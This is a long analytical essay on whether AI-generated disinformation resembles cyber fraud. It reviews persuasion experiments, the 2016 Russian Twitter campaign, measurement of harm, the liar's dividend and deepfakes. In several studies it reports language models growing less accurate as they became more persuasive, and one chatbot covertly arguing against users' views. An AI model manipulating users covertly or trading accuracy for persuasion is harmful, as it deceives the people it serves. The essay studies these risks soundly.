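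### Belief, attitude, action and trust

"Changing minds" can mean at least four things, and people often cite a study of one as evidence about another. Suppose a false story accuses a mayor of taking a bribe. A reader may believe the claim, think less of the mayor (a change of attitude), vote against her or sign a petition to remove her, or lose trust in politicians or the news generally.

One of these effects can occur without the others. A loyal supporter may believe that the mayor took the bribe and vote for her anyway, while an opponent who doubts the story may share it because it is useful. A fraudster only needs the victim to act, so the belief need not last beyond the payment. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes, and some measure beliefs or actions. Few measure general trust, and a loss of trust is easier to discuss as a harm than to use as evidence that a particular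 message worked.

### Articles written by AI

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether propaganda articles changed 8,221 American adults' belief in specific claims (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, write three new articles on each topic. Each person read articles on two topics and then said whether they agreed with each topic's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. For comparison, they also answered the same question about four other topics without reading an article.

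| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from improved instructions, best one on each topic | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive the AI was, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic by how well it had performed with these same readers. A propagandist would have to choose without those results. If we exclude that row, GPT-3 roughly matched the human propagandists but did not beat them. Wack and colleagues found much the same when DC Weekly's operators switched to AI. So for articles, AI has made a given level of persuasion cheaper without clearly raising p.

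The experiment may also overstate how far the articles changed people's minds. People answered right after reading, most of them probably had no firm view on the subjects, and some may only have repeated what they had just read. The experiment did not measure how many would still have agreed a week later.

### What conversation adds

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The experiments collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

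The average combination of model and instructions moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move it by 15.9 points. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. This raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the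 candidate than among supporters. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shift reached double digits.

Someone whose support for Trump rises from 20 to 23 points will almost certainly still vote against him. Across the experiments, people changed their views most on obscure factual claims, a good deal on policies and a ballot measure, and, understandably, least on two candidates they had been hearing about for years. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it suggests that false content can more easily make people believe something new about a politician than change how they vote.

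Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, most of whom were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

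| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

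When the researchers contacted participants again between five and ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The best support for prediction 3 is that, in conversations people have agreed to have, AI persuades more people than a written message does and more than almost any human opponent would. This does not establish whether people have many such conversations outside studies.

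### Persuasion and accuracy

The models in these experiments mostly used true claims to argue for ordinary policies, so their success isn't direct evidence about disinformation. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% wrong, compared with averages of fewer than six claims and 16% wrong.

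The evidence suggests that people were persuaded by the number of claims rather than by their falsity, and that the errors were a by-product of producing so many. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use real information. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

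The 2026 contest with human experts gives clearer evidence that false claims do little to weaken persuasion. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people thought the partner had lied or made things up. A disinformer may therefore gain nothing from lying when true evidence is available. But many disinformers have no true evidence for what they want people to believe, so it matters a great deal to them that invented evidence works about as well.

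### Messages tailored to the reader

Mazurczyk and colleagues expected disinformation to move, as phishing did, from mass mailings to personal messages. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) warned that software can infer people's personalities from what they read, and that generative AI can then write political advertisements for each person without human supervision. They called this combination a "manipulation machine".

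Tailoring political arguments to the reader has made them little more persuasive in most tests so far. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found that its tailored messages were, on average, no more persuasive than its generic ones. The 2025 experiments with 19 models tried three ways of personalising a conversation, which together added an average of 0.43 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring or from interaction. Their finding on interaction conflicts with the 19-model experiments, in which conversations persuaded people more than written messages did. Argyle and colleagues used controversial American issues, on which many people's views may have been too settled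 for any method to change much.

In phishing, by contrast, AI personalisation more than doubled the click rate in the university trial by Czybik and colleagues. This is probably because a personal detail makes the email look genuine, since a real colleague would know which project the recipient works on. An argument for higher taxes doesn't need to look genuine in this way, and knowing the reader's age or party doesn't provide better evidence for it. Cybercrime is therefore a poor guide to how tailoring affects persuasion, although tailoring could still help a disinformer who poses as someone the reader knows.

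### From opinion to action

Sponsors often want people to do something, and a change of opinion poorly predicts whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who talked with an AI that encouraged them to sign were more likely to do so than people who discussed something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website.

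How much a conversation changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Supplying information was among the best ways to change opinions and the least effective of the eight tested ways to get signatures, though it still worked. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

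This result complicates the common argument that propaganda matters little because it mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Such people have little room to change their opinion, but they may be the very people a message can move to sign, donate or turn up. However, signing a petition during a paid survey is easy, and the results may not extend to actions that take more effort or risk.

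Of the political experiments, the 2026 contest was most like a scam because it ended by asking participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI persuader raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had once raised money for the same charity. When participants could give again about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. A fraudster needs only one payment, so this evidence suggests that AI's greater persuasiveness is more useful for fraud than for changing public opinion lastingly.

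### What people saw in 2016

Researchers can control who sees a message in an experiment, but not in a real campaign. Eady and colleagues linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the eight months before the 2016 election. They estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency.

Most of those people could have seen very little, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. Users who identified as strong Republicans, most of whom presumably already intended to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

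Eady and colleagues compared people's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election, and with how they said they had voted. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, how polarised they thought politics was, or their votes. Their central estimate was that the posts reduced Trump's vote share by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78.

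The upper end of that range is about the size of his margin in Wisconsin, so the study makes a decisive effect unlikely but can't exclude one. The study was observational, since nobody randomly assigned people to see Russian posts, and it covered only Twitter. It also couldn't measure the effect of the material that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and released, or any effect on people's faith in elections. Most importantly, it examined posts that people wrote by hand and that users could scroll past. It is strong evidence that wide reach doesn't imply wide persuasion, but it provides little evidence about AI conversation.

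### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment from November 2026 that fills part of that gap. The researchers built a chatbot service with familiar features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a version that quietly argued against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them on the subject.

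| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single conversation had about ten times the effect. The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the chatbot having few chances to discuss the topic. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased chatbot had talked with it about basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% never had such a conversation.

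A lack of openings can't fully explain why the hidden arguments had a smaller effect. If they had no effect on people who never encountered them, their average effect on the other 60% was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The difference in format probably contributed, since the hidden arguments were passing remarks, at most one per session, while the open conversation was entirely about the issue. Timing probably contributed too, because the final survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of some hidden arguments had weeks to fade.

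The experiment supports sceptics of AI persuasion more strongly than anything from 2016, because it used a capable chatbot, random assignment and people who had grown used to the service. If anything, the design made hidden persuasion more likely to work, because the researchers chose a topic on which few people have fixed views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The result also shows how limited the 2016 data are. Eady and colleagues could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for nearly all the attitudes they measured, and that is about six times the effect of the biased chatbot.

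### Why large effects shrink

Studies pay people for their attention. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they continued for seven on average, which suggests they didn't find the conversations very tedious. But they had already agreed to take part. Someone who opens a phone to check the football scores hasn't agreed to engage with an argument, and may see a rival one a minute later.

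Loyalty can also make people discount an argument because of where it comes from. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read a warning that the model had learned from sources that leaned towards the opposing party, and this made ChatGPT less persuasive. People would probably resist openly partisan chatbots in the same way, which gives a propagandist a reason to hide the chatbot's sponsor.

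A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles can reduce a campaign's effect. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in 20 to have a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, and that everyone who changes their answer also changes their vote. The campaign then changes 21% of 5%, or about 1% of all votes, enough to reverse a result as close as Wisconsin's. But if only about a seventh of the effect lasts until election day, roughly the share that survived five to ten months in the contest with human experts, the campaign changes about 0.15% of votes, well short of the 0.385% it needs.

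A sponsor could reduce the fading by waiting until the last week. But the 21-point shift concerned an unfamiliar policy, and people's views of presidential candidates shift much less. The campaign would also need 50,000 willing participants in a state of a million voters. Finding that many people who want to discuss an election with a stranger would be much harder than paying for the software, which would cost $4,500 at nine cents per long conversation, the rate estimated earlier for the dating apps.

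### Whether the fears are overblown

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says that questions remain about whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The disagreement is about how the campaigns affect readers, since few people now doubt that AI helps propagandists write.

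Sceptics can argue that poor writing never held propagandists back. Most people see little disinformation, and those who see a lot tend to agree with it already. Ordinary political advertising has far larger budgets, yet it shifts votes by less than one percentage point, according to the estimate Vargiu and Nai give. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. They argue that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have a large effect, and would then face regulators and angry customers.

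More worried researchers reply that conversation is a new medium whose limits nobody knows yet. The persuaders in the 2026 contest were strangers to the people they talked with, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Scammers already use AI to build relationships over weeks before asking for anything. No experiment covered here has tested a persona that does the same and then brings up politics. Such a persona would differ from both a stranger in a single conversation and an assistant that drops in an occasional remark.

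People may also raise the subject themselves, which would remove the shortage of openings. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. It argues that a chatbot gives such claims more credibility than any social media post could. This is plausible, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour is paying attention and wants an answer. But the episode shows only that the tools repeated the claims. It is unknown how many people asked about them, believed the answer or voted differently.

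On present evidence, the sceptics are right about posts, articles and chatbots that occasionally slip in a remark. They have less reason to be confident about long conversations that people choose to have. Prediction 3 is therefore true of such conversations, which influence operations have so far used much less than fraudsters have.

Some researchers think the dispute focuses too much on persuasion. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren about Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that pays or recruits influencers to spread invented stories. Their team followed 11 of these stories, which claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy and his wife had made extravagant purchases, including a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had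 previously mentioned Zelenskyy together with Cartier, for example, so the team could measure that story's success by counting posts on X that contained both words. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

Linvill argues that the campaign aims to change what people talk about, and that this can be as powerful as changing what they think, because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. If so, p is the wrong measure of success, since a post helps the campaign by keeping attention on Zelenskyy's supposed purchases, whatever its author believes. The 8% figure is good evidence that invented stories can take up a large part of a public conversation for a week, although counting keywords can't separate people who believed the stories from people who mocked or corrected them. It is so far only a hypothesis that policymakers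 then act on that conversation.

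## Why harm to beliefs differs from loss of property

When scammers moved from letters to email, the damage they did stayed the same. Someone who pays a false $2,000 invoice loses $2,000 whether it came by post or online, so banks and police could keep counting losses as before. Prediction 4 is that the kind of harm disinformation does also stays the same.

The prediction is mostly right if it only compares a lie in print with the same lie online, since a forged story could ruin a mayor's reputation long before the internet. But the case for treating disinformation as a cyber threat depends on a stronger claim, that its harm resembles the harm of fraud closely enough for the same ways of counting and repairing it to work. Security researchers sometimes write as if this were true. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025)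 describes social networks as a common route for attacks that "compromise end-user beliefs", using the word security staff use for a hacked account. An account's owner can notice the intrusion, report it and change the password, but it is much less clear who could do the equivalent for a belief.

### Six differences

Fraud takes people's property, while disinformation changes what they believe. A fraud victim might pay $2,000 for a holiday flat that does not exist. Disinformation can lead a voter to believe an invented story about the mayor taking bribes and vote against her.

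| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss have a date? | Yes, the day she paid | No |
| Does the victim find out and complain? | Yes, when she arrives at the address | Not while he believes the story |
| Does the victim pass the harm on? | Rarely | Yes, whenever he repeats the story convincingly |
| Is the person deceived also the person harmed? | Yes | Only in part; the mayor and the city's residents are harmed too |
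| Can anyone repay the loss? | Yes, with $2,000 | No |
| Who decides that the content was false? | Her bank or a court | Nobody whom all sides accept |

Anna's bank statement shows the date and amount of her loss. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton et al., 2012) observes that online crime most commonly affects ordinary people as a charge they dispute. Ben has no such record of when he changed his mind. He may have distrusted the mayor for years, in which case the story made little difference, and he probably couldn't say how much it changed his view.

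Ben also has no reason to complain, because anyone who sees that a story is false stops believing it. This makes surveys a poor guide to how many people disinformation has deceived. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites a 2019 poll in which 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. But people can report only the made-up news they recognised, so the figure leaves out every story that fooled them. It probably also includes some true stories that they thought were made up.

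A false belief can spread from one victim to the next. Suppose a story deceives 1,000 people directly, and each believer convinces half a person on average. The first 1,000 then convince 500 others, who convince 250, and so on, until 2,000 people believe it. Anna can't lose her friends' money by telling them about the flat. (There are exceptions, such as pyramid schemes, in which victims recruit their friends.)

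The mayor may lose her job over a story that never deceived her, and residents who never saw the story will live under her successor. Fraud can also harm someone other than the person deceived, as when a clerk believes a false invoice and the employer loses the money, but an auditor can trace that loss to the clerk's payment. Nobody can trace a change of mayor to Ben in this way, because he cast one vote among thousands and had other reasons for it.

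Anna's bank can repay her because any $2,000 is as useful to her as the $2,000 she sent. Ben may read a correction and accept it, which would do more to repair his beliefs than learning the truth would do to restore Anna's savings. But the correction doesn't give the mayor back a vote that Ben has already cast.

Fraud produces disputes about the facts too. Anderson and colleagues report that banks wrongly deny some claims, and that merchants may falsely say a customer entered a PIN to shift the loss to someone else. Still, everyone accepts that banks and courts have to settle such cases, and the question is usually narrow, such as whether Anna authorised the payment and got what she paid for. Much political disinformation mixes claims a court could settle, such as that the mayor took a bribe, with claims it could not, such as that she has "ruined the city".

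### Why votes do not add up like dollars

Each scam victim adds to the total loss. As the Wisconsin comparison showed, changed votes gain a campaign nothing unless there are enough to overturn the winning margin. They also harm the election only if they reach that number.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 voters see a false story about a candidate and that it reduces her margin by 1,000 votes. She still takes office if she would otherwise have won by 50,000 votes, but she loses by 100 if she would have won by 900. Even with the same reach and persuasiveness, whether the story changes who governs depends on how everyone else voted.

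This means the harm cannot be divided among several stories in the usual way, by asking what would have happened without each one. Suppose the candidate leads by 900 votes and each false story loses her 500.

| Number of stories | Votes lost from her lead | Does she lose? | Would removing one story have saved her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | No | She did not need saving |
| 2 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
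| 3 | 1,500 | Yes | No |

Unlike dollar losses, the harms attributed to individual stories may not add up to the total harm. With two stories, the candidate lost but would have won if either one had been removed. An analyst who attributed to each story the harm it caused would count two lost elections instead of one. With three stories, the candidate would still have lost if any one of them had been removed, so the same method attributes no harm to any story and the total comes to zero.

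An economist could reply that the effects of separate stories are easier to add up before the vote, when nobody knows the margin. Suppose every result from a 50,000-vote win to a 50,000-vote defeat for the candidate is equally likely. A story that loses her 1,000 votes changes the winner only if she would otherwise have won by fewer than that, which is 1,000 of the 100,000 possible margins, or 1%. A second story of the same size adds about another 1%, so these expected effects can be summed, at least while they are small.

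The reply is correct, but it gives a probability, not a loss. To turn 1% into a sum of money, someone has to put a price on the candidate's defeat, which many voters will regard as a benefit. Hardly anyone except the thief regards Anna's loss that way. Unlike a total for fraud, a total for a changed election would therefore require an analyst to take sides.

Even when the candidate wins by a safe 49,000 votes, the story still does harm. The candidate may have lost friends over it, and a million people have seen a lie about the person who governs them. There is no common unit for comparing these harms with each other or with the election result.

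### How researchers count losses from cybercrime

Anderson and colleagues wrote their study at the request of the UK Ministry of Defence, after a 2011 report by the company Detica put the annual cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion. Experts and the press widely disbelieved the report, especially the £21 billion it attributed to companies, mostly for stolen business secrets and espionage. Anderson and colleagues instead separated what criminals earn from the cost to society, which they divided into direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. The table applies their categories to phishing and to the story about the mayor.

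| Category | Phishing | Invented story about a mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | Money taken from accounts | A contractor's fee, or nothing |
| Direct losses | The money, time spent resetting accounts, distress | The mayor's lost salary, legal bills and distress |
| Indirect losses | Less use of online banking, so higher costs for branch staff | Less trust in the news or in local government |
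| Defence costs | Spam filters, training, policing | Fact-checkers, moderators |

All four rows have an entry for the mayor's story, so the framework is of some use for disinformation. But only the fee, the salary and the bills for lawyers and defence have an obvious price, and these leave out what most people worry about. Defence spending is a particularly bad measure of harm because it rises with alarm. Anderson and colleagues found that the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. If a government panicked about disinformation and hired thousands of moderators, the measured cost would rise even if the amount of disinformation did not.

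Figures for cybercrime losses are often unreliable too. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains how one answer can produce most of an estimate. If a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total.

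Such errors mostly push the total upwards, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. In a 2006 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate. The commission's estimates of identity theft went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, and these swings reflect the method more than changes in the amount stolen.

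Losses are also rare and concentrated. In one survey of 4,000 people, 4.25% had suffered identity theft and 1.7% of those blamed phishing, so about three people represented every phishing victim in the country. If only 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% habitually lie, up to half of the reported losses may be invented. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the surveys that existed at the time should not be trusted at all.

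Their criticism applies less to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion for 2025, because the FBI adds up the losses in complaints instead of scaling up a sample. A false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to that total, whereas scaling up a sample could turn it into billions. The total still has other faults, because some victims exaggerate their losses and others never file a complaint.

Figures for fraud and disinformation are both imprecise. The difference is that fraud has an actual total, which surveys estimate poorly. Each stolen dollar left an account on a particular day, and researchers can check survey answers against payment records, such as the British industry's figure of £135 million for online card fraud in 2010. Better methods have also improved the estimates. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the follow-up to the 2012 study, reports that several victim surveys now agree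 that about half of all property crime takes place online.

Better sampling would not produce a loss figure for disinformation. A survey would have to ask people which of their beliefs are false, and they would answer that none are. Researchers can instead ask whether people believe a particular false claim, as the persuasion experiments did. This produces a percentage for each claim, but a 5% rise in belief that a mayor took a bribe cannot be added to a 5% rise in belief that a vaccine is poisonous to give a total loss.

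### The liar's dividend

Fake content can also do harm without deceiving anyone, by giving dishonest people an excuse to dismiss real evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains their theory that once people learn convincing fakes exist, they more readily believe someone who falsely calls a genuine recording fake.

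Schiff and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party, none of them still in office. Some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician called the report false. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters for their support. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response.

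Both excuses worked against written reports. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw an excuse. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

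Schiff and colleagues tested each of the excuses in two experiments with video and found a clear effect in only one of the four cases, when the politician attacked opponents just after the 2022 elections. They suggest that people find video harder to dismiss. It has probably become easier to dismiss since then, because anyone can now make a realistic video with generative AI, but we can't tell from these experiments how much easier.

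The experiments also leave it unclear how much of the dividend comes from fakes. Politicians denied true stories long before anyone could generate a video. In the one experiment that compared claiming misinformation with a plain denial, the claim raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than the denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It raised support by 0.10 more than an apology did. So the experiments show that lying about a scandal raises a politician's support, and raises it more than admitting the scandal does, but they don't show that awareness of fakes has made lying more effective than it used to be.

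In a roughly similar kind of fraud, a cardholder buys something, keeps it and tells the bank that a thief used the card. The lie is believable only because card theft is common. But the bank can check the claim against its records of the delivery address and the device, and if it believes the lie, it loses a known sum. Voters who believe a politician's false excuse lose the chance to hold the politician to account, and they do not know that they have lost it.

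The liar's dividend also makes it impossible to trace the damage to a particular attack. A politician can benefit from deepfakes that other people made, about other subjects and for other reasons, including fakes that journalists exposed within the hour.

### What happens to recordings as evidence

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings keep ordinary testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes they correct a lie directly. In 1974 President Nixon denied knowing about the Watergate cover-up, and aides who believed him repeated the denial to the public, until a tape showed him ordering the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation. More often, people have a reason to tell the truth about what happened because they know someone nearby may have recorded it. Rini thinks this second effect is more important, and that deepfakes threaten both.

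The philosopher Don Fallis describes the threat as a loss of information. When fakes are easy to make, he told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), videos will be "no more probative, than a drawing". An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes, and that a hidden camera catches 20 of them. If faking a video is so difficult that only one of the 900 honest officials appears in a fake, then 20 of the 21 videos are genuine, and a viewer who believes what a video shows will be right 95% of the time. If faking becomes so easy that 90 honest officials appear in fakes, only 20 of the 110 videos are genuine, and the viewer will be right 18% of the time. The 20 genuine videos have then lost most of their value as evidence, even though nobody has tampered with them.

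Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks such fears rest on a mistake about why people trust recordings. He argues that people rely on a practice with rules rather than on the difficulty of forgery. Photographers could always alter pictures, and digital editing made it easy, but newspapers kept printing trustworthy photographs because the profession punishes those who doctor them. Witnesses can also check one another, he adds, so losing one independent source of evidence need not discredit the rest. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also disputes the conclusions of Rini and Fallis, and doubts that deepfakes are especially good at producing believable political falsehoods.

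Habgood-Coote's argument is persuasive for footage that a news organisation filmed or checked. In the example, a viewer who looked only at videos from a careful broadcaster might still be right 95% of the time. The argument is weaker for recordings by people who are not bound by professional standards. Rini describes a Japanese reporter who accused a senior official of sexual harassment in 2018 and had recorded him on her phone. The official said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but the public did not believe him and he soon had to resign. An unknown person with a genuine recording would now have more difficulty being believed, and the loss falls most heavily on such people because they cannot point to a reputation or an editor's checks.

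Doubt about a video can matter even when the video is real. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed the president of Gabon in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup.

### Distrust that falls on true reports

Mazurczyk and colleagues predict in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI* that AI will increase distrust in news. Even a little more distrust is harmful when most reports are true. Suppose someone reads 200 news reports, of which 190 are true and 10 false, and believes them all. After a year of warnings about fakes, they reject half of what they read, without getting any better at telling true reports from false ones. They now avoid five false beliefs but miss 95 true ones.

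Fraud is an ordinary property crime, but it also harms beliefs. Among the indirect losses from cybercrime, Anderson and colleagues list people's reluctance to use online banking and the banks' lost opportunity to write to customers by email. Phishing made genuine messages from banks suspect, just as fabricated stories may make genuine news suspect. Like distrust of the news, this harm can't be assigned to individual victims. But a bank can write by post, keep its branches open and calculate the extra expense, while a newspaper whose readers have stopped believing it has no other channel that they still trust.

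There is little evidence that fakes cause general distrust. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect compared with no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. Only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no response said they trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. One statement by one politician is also a weak test of how years of fakes might affect trust.

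### How much the two kinds of harm overlap

Fraud and disinformation both work through false belief, which is why they share so many techniques of deception. Anna lost her money because she believed the flat was genuine. But her belief harmed her only because it led to a payment. If she had believed the same thing and booked another flat, she would have lost nothing, and a loss figure could safely be calculated without her. Ben's case has no equivalent of the payment. His vote comes closest, but it is secret, it may have had other causes, and it matters only in combination with other people's votes.

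A better argument is that fraud also harms people in ways that loss figures miss. Anderson and colleagues count distress as a direct loss in principle but leave it out because it is hard to measure and victims generally can't sue for it. They note that distress is usually worst when a bank refuses to believe the victim. Victims also lose time. In a small American survey of identity theft victims helped by a support centre, the average victim in 2009 spent 68 hours repairing the damage. Sextortion of teenagers is an extreme example of harm that loss figures miss, since the victims usually lose little money.

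So measurability does not neatly separate fraud from disinformation. They still differ because a distressed fraud victim is an identifiable person who usually knows what happened and can ask the police for help. Much of the harm from political disinformation has no such victim.

Disinformation can also cause measurable harm. False news that drives up a share price leaves late buyers with losses that can be calculated to the cent. Schiff and colleagues link political misinformation to the violence that followed the 2020 US election, and violence injures people and damages buildings. A false story about a vaccine could make people ill.

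Counting injuries is easier than showing how many of them a falsehood caused. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 people who saw a story against a vaccine fall ill, compared with 200 of 100,000 similar people who did not see it. The story may have caused 100 illnesses, although no doctor could say which of the 300 patients would have stayed healthy without the story. Public health researchers use the same reasoning to study smoking and air pollution. The calculation fails if the groups differed from the start, and people who read stories against vaccines often distrusted vaccines already. It can work when researchers have good data on who saw which stories, but they rarely do.

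Prediction 4 therefore holds for disinformation that takes money from identifiable people, such as fake news about shares. It partly holds where a falsehood leads to illness or violence, because investigators can count the injuries but will usually disagree about the cause. It fails for harm to elections, reputations and public trust, which are the harms most people have in mind when they call disinformation a threat.

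### Shared political knowledge as a target

Security thinking may still help with harms to public trust if it considers targets larger than a computer. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) propose treating a whole political community as an information system. They argue that the usual approaches to cybersecurity, which deal with conflict between states or the integrity of individual systems, do not explain attacks on people's expectations and common understandings.

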